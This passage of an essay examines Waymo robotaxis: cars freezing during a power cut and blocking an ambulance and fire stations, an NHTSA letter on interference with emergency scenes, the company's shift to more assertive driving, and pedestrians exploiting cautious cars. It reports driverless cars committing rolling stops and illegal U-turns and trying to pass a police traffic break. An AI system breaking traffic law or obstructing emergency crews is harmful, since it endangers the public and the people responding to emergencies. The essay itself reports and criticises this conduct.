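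Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could "more decisively" cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. But Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some sort of proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

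Other stoppages seem to have little to do with caution. Silicon Canals reports that on 4 July 2026, several Waymos got stuck in traffic around San Francisco's fireworks, ran out of battery while idling, and had to be towed. Less cautious cars would have been stuck in the same traffic.

Stops at emergency scenes are harder to classify. In March 2026, a Waymo stopped across a street in Austin in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the ambulance had to reverse and take another route. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Blocks Ambulance From Reaching Mass Shooting*, Waymo said only that the car had been on its way to a pickup. Its statement doesn't explain the stop. The car may have calculated that every movement was unsafe, or it may have failed to recognize what was in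 front of it.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took the second view of such cases in general. In an open letter to driverless car developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had blocked ambulances, but they had also driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the excuse that emergencies are rare. The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target.

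If a self-driving car drives into an emergency scene it doesn't recognise, the problem is recognition rather than too much caution, and raising or lowering its safety margin won't help. The same failure could make one car stop in front of a fire engine and another drive past a police cordon.

When a self-driving car stops and stays stopped, someone has to move it. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing in March 2026 that emergency crews were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. During the power cut, one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. The company replied that emergency workers had themselves asked for a way to move the cars, and that it wanted them to have to do so as rarely as possible.

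### More assertive cars

Waymo had begun to make its cars less cautious before the power cut. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, says the company has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He calls this necessary for operating more cars in busy San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars now hesitate less, pass closer to obstacles and overtake faster.

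The cars also seem to have copied some bad human habits. The Wall Street Journal documented illegal U-turns and rolling stops, in which a car slows at a stop sign without halting. A car can roll through a stop sign at an empty junction without endangering anyone or coming close to another vehicle, so a guarantee about collisions would not forbid it. Designers who also want a car to obey traffic law have to write that law into the specification.

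EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style* links to a report that Waymo would file a voluntary software recall over its cars' behaviour near school buses. This is more serious than a rolling stop, since children may be crossing, but the assertive update may not be the cause. The update also may not explain an incident on a Bay Area motorway, where police had slowed the traffic to clear debris. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers had to steer their patrol cars into the path of a Waymo that was trying to get past them.

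*Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a *WIRED* article from April 2026, describes a meeting in which city officials told NHTSA that the assertive cars were blocking emergency crews more often. This suggests that too much caution wasn't the main reason for the blockages. Carroll described "backsliding" and said the cars were committing more traffic violations. The city's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said "Their default is to freeze" and complained that they now often blocked fire stations.

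These are complaints, not measured rates, and Waymo had more cars on the road, so incidents could have risen even if each car had improved. Still, the officials describe cars that break rules in ordinary traffic and freeze in unusual situations. Reducing the cars' safety margins in ordinary traffic evidently didn't stop the freezing.

### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

People may also learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses crossings as a game of chicken, in which two players head for the same spot and each hopes the other will give way. With a human driver, the pedestrian waits, because the driver may be distracted or drunk. With a self-driving car, as he explains in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian knows it will be paying attention and will follow the law, so she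 steps out and the car stops.

As an invented example, suppose a woman saves 10 seconds by crossing before a car, and considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or nearly four months. She gains by stepping out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in a million. If one human driver in 10,000 fails to stop, she should wait for human drivers, but she can step out in front of a self-driving car if she believes it fails less than once in a million times.

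Millard-Ball's argument also requires her to know which kind of car is coming, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. In the example, if she cannot tell self-driving cars from others and even 2 per cent of cars have human drivers, her risk is two in a million and she should still wait. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so this uncertainty protects them less than it would protect a self-driving car that looked like any other.

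Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to act "with impunity" around self-driving cars because the cars are cautious, according to UC Santa Cruz. He thinks this may slow the cars down so much in cities that fewer people want them, but that it could also make neighbourhoods better places to walk. His model assumes that pedestrians care only about time and injury, though people may also wait out of politeness or habit, or because they don't trust the car.

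Some people say they exploit the cars' caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who pulls in front of them because she expects them to give way. One driver's account can't show how common this is, and she was in a car, so a mistake would probably have only dented a door. Others in the same discussion thought Waymos had become more aggressive, which would make cutting them off riskier.

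If many people began stepping into the road because they expected self-driving cars to stop, this would weaken the assumptions behind the cars' safety models. Designers can treat a sudden step into the road as unforeseeable only while it is rare. Once it became common, they would have to allow for it by making the cars drive more slowly past everyone on the pavement, which would make it even easier for people to step out.

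Assertive driving could interrupt this cycle by making the car's reaction less certain, but it may also make law-abiding pedestrians feel less safe. The Wall Street Journal describes a man named Schreiber who was crossing at a crosswalk in front of a Waymo. The car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front, which caught him off guard. It had waited until he was out of its way, so it may never have put him in danger. Its passengers would barely have noticed the delay if it had waited another second or two, until he was nearer the kerb.
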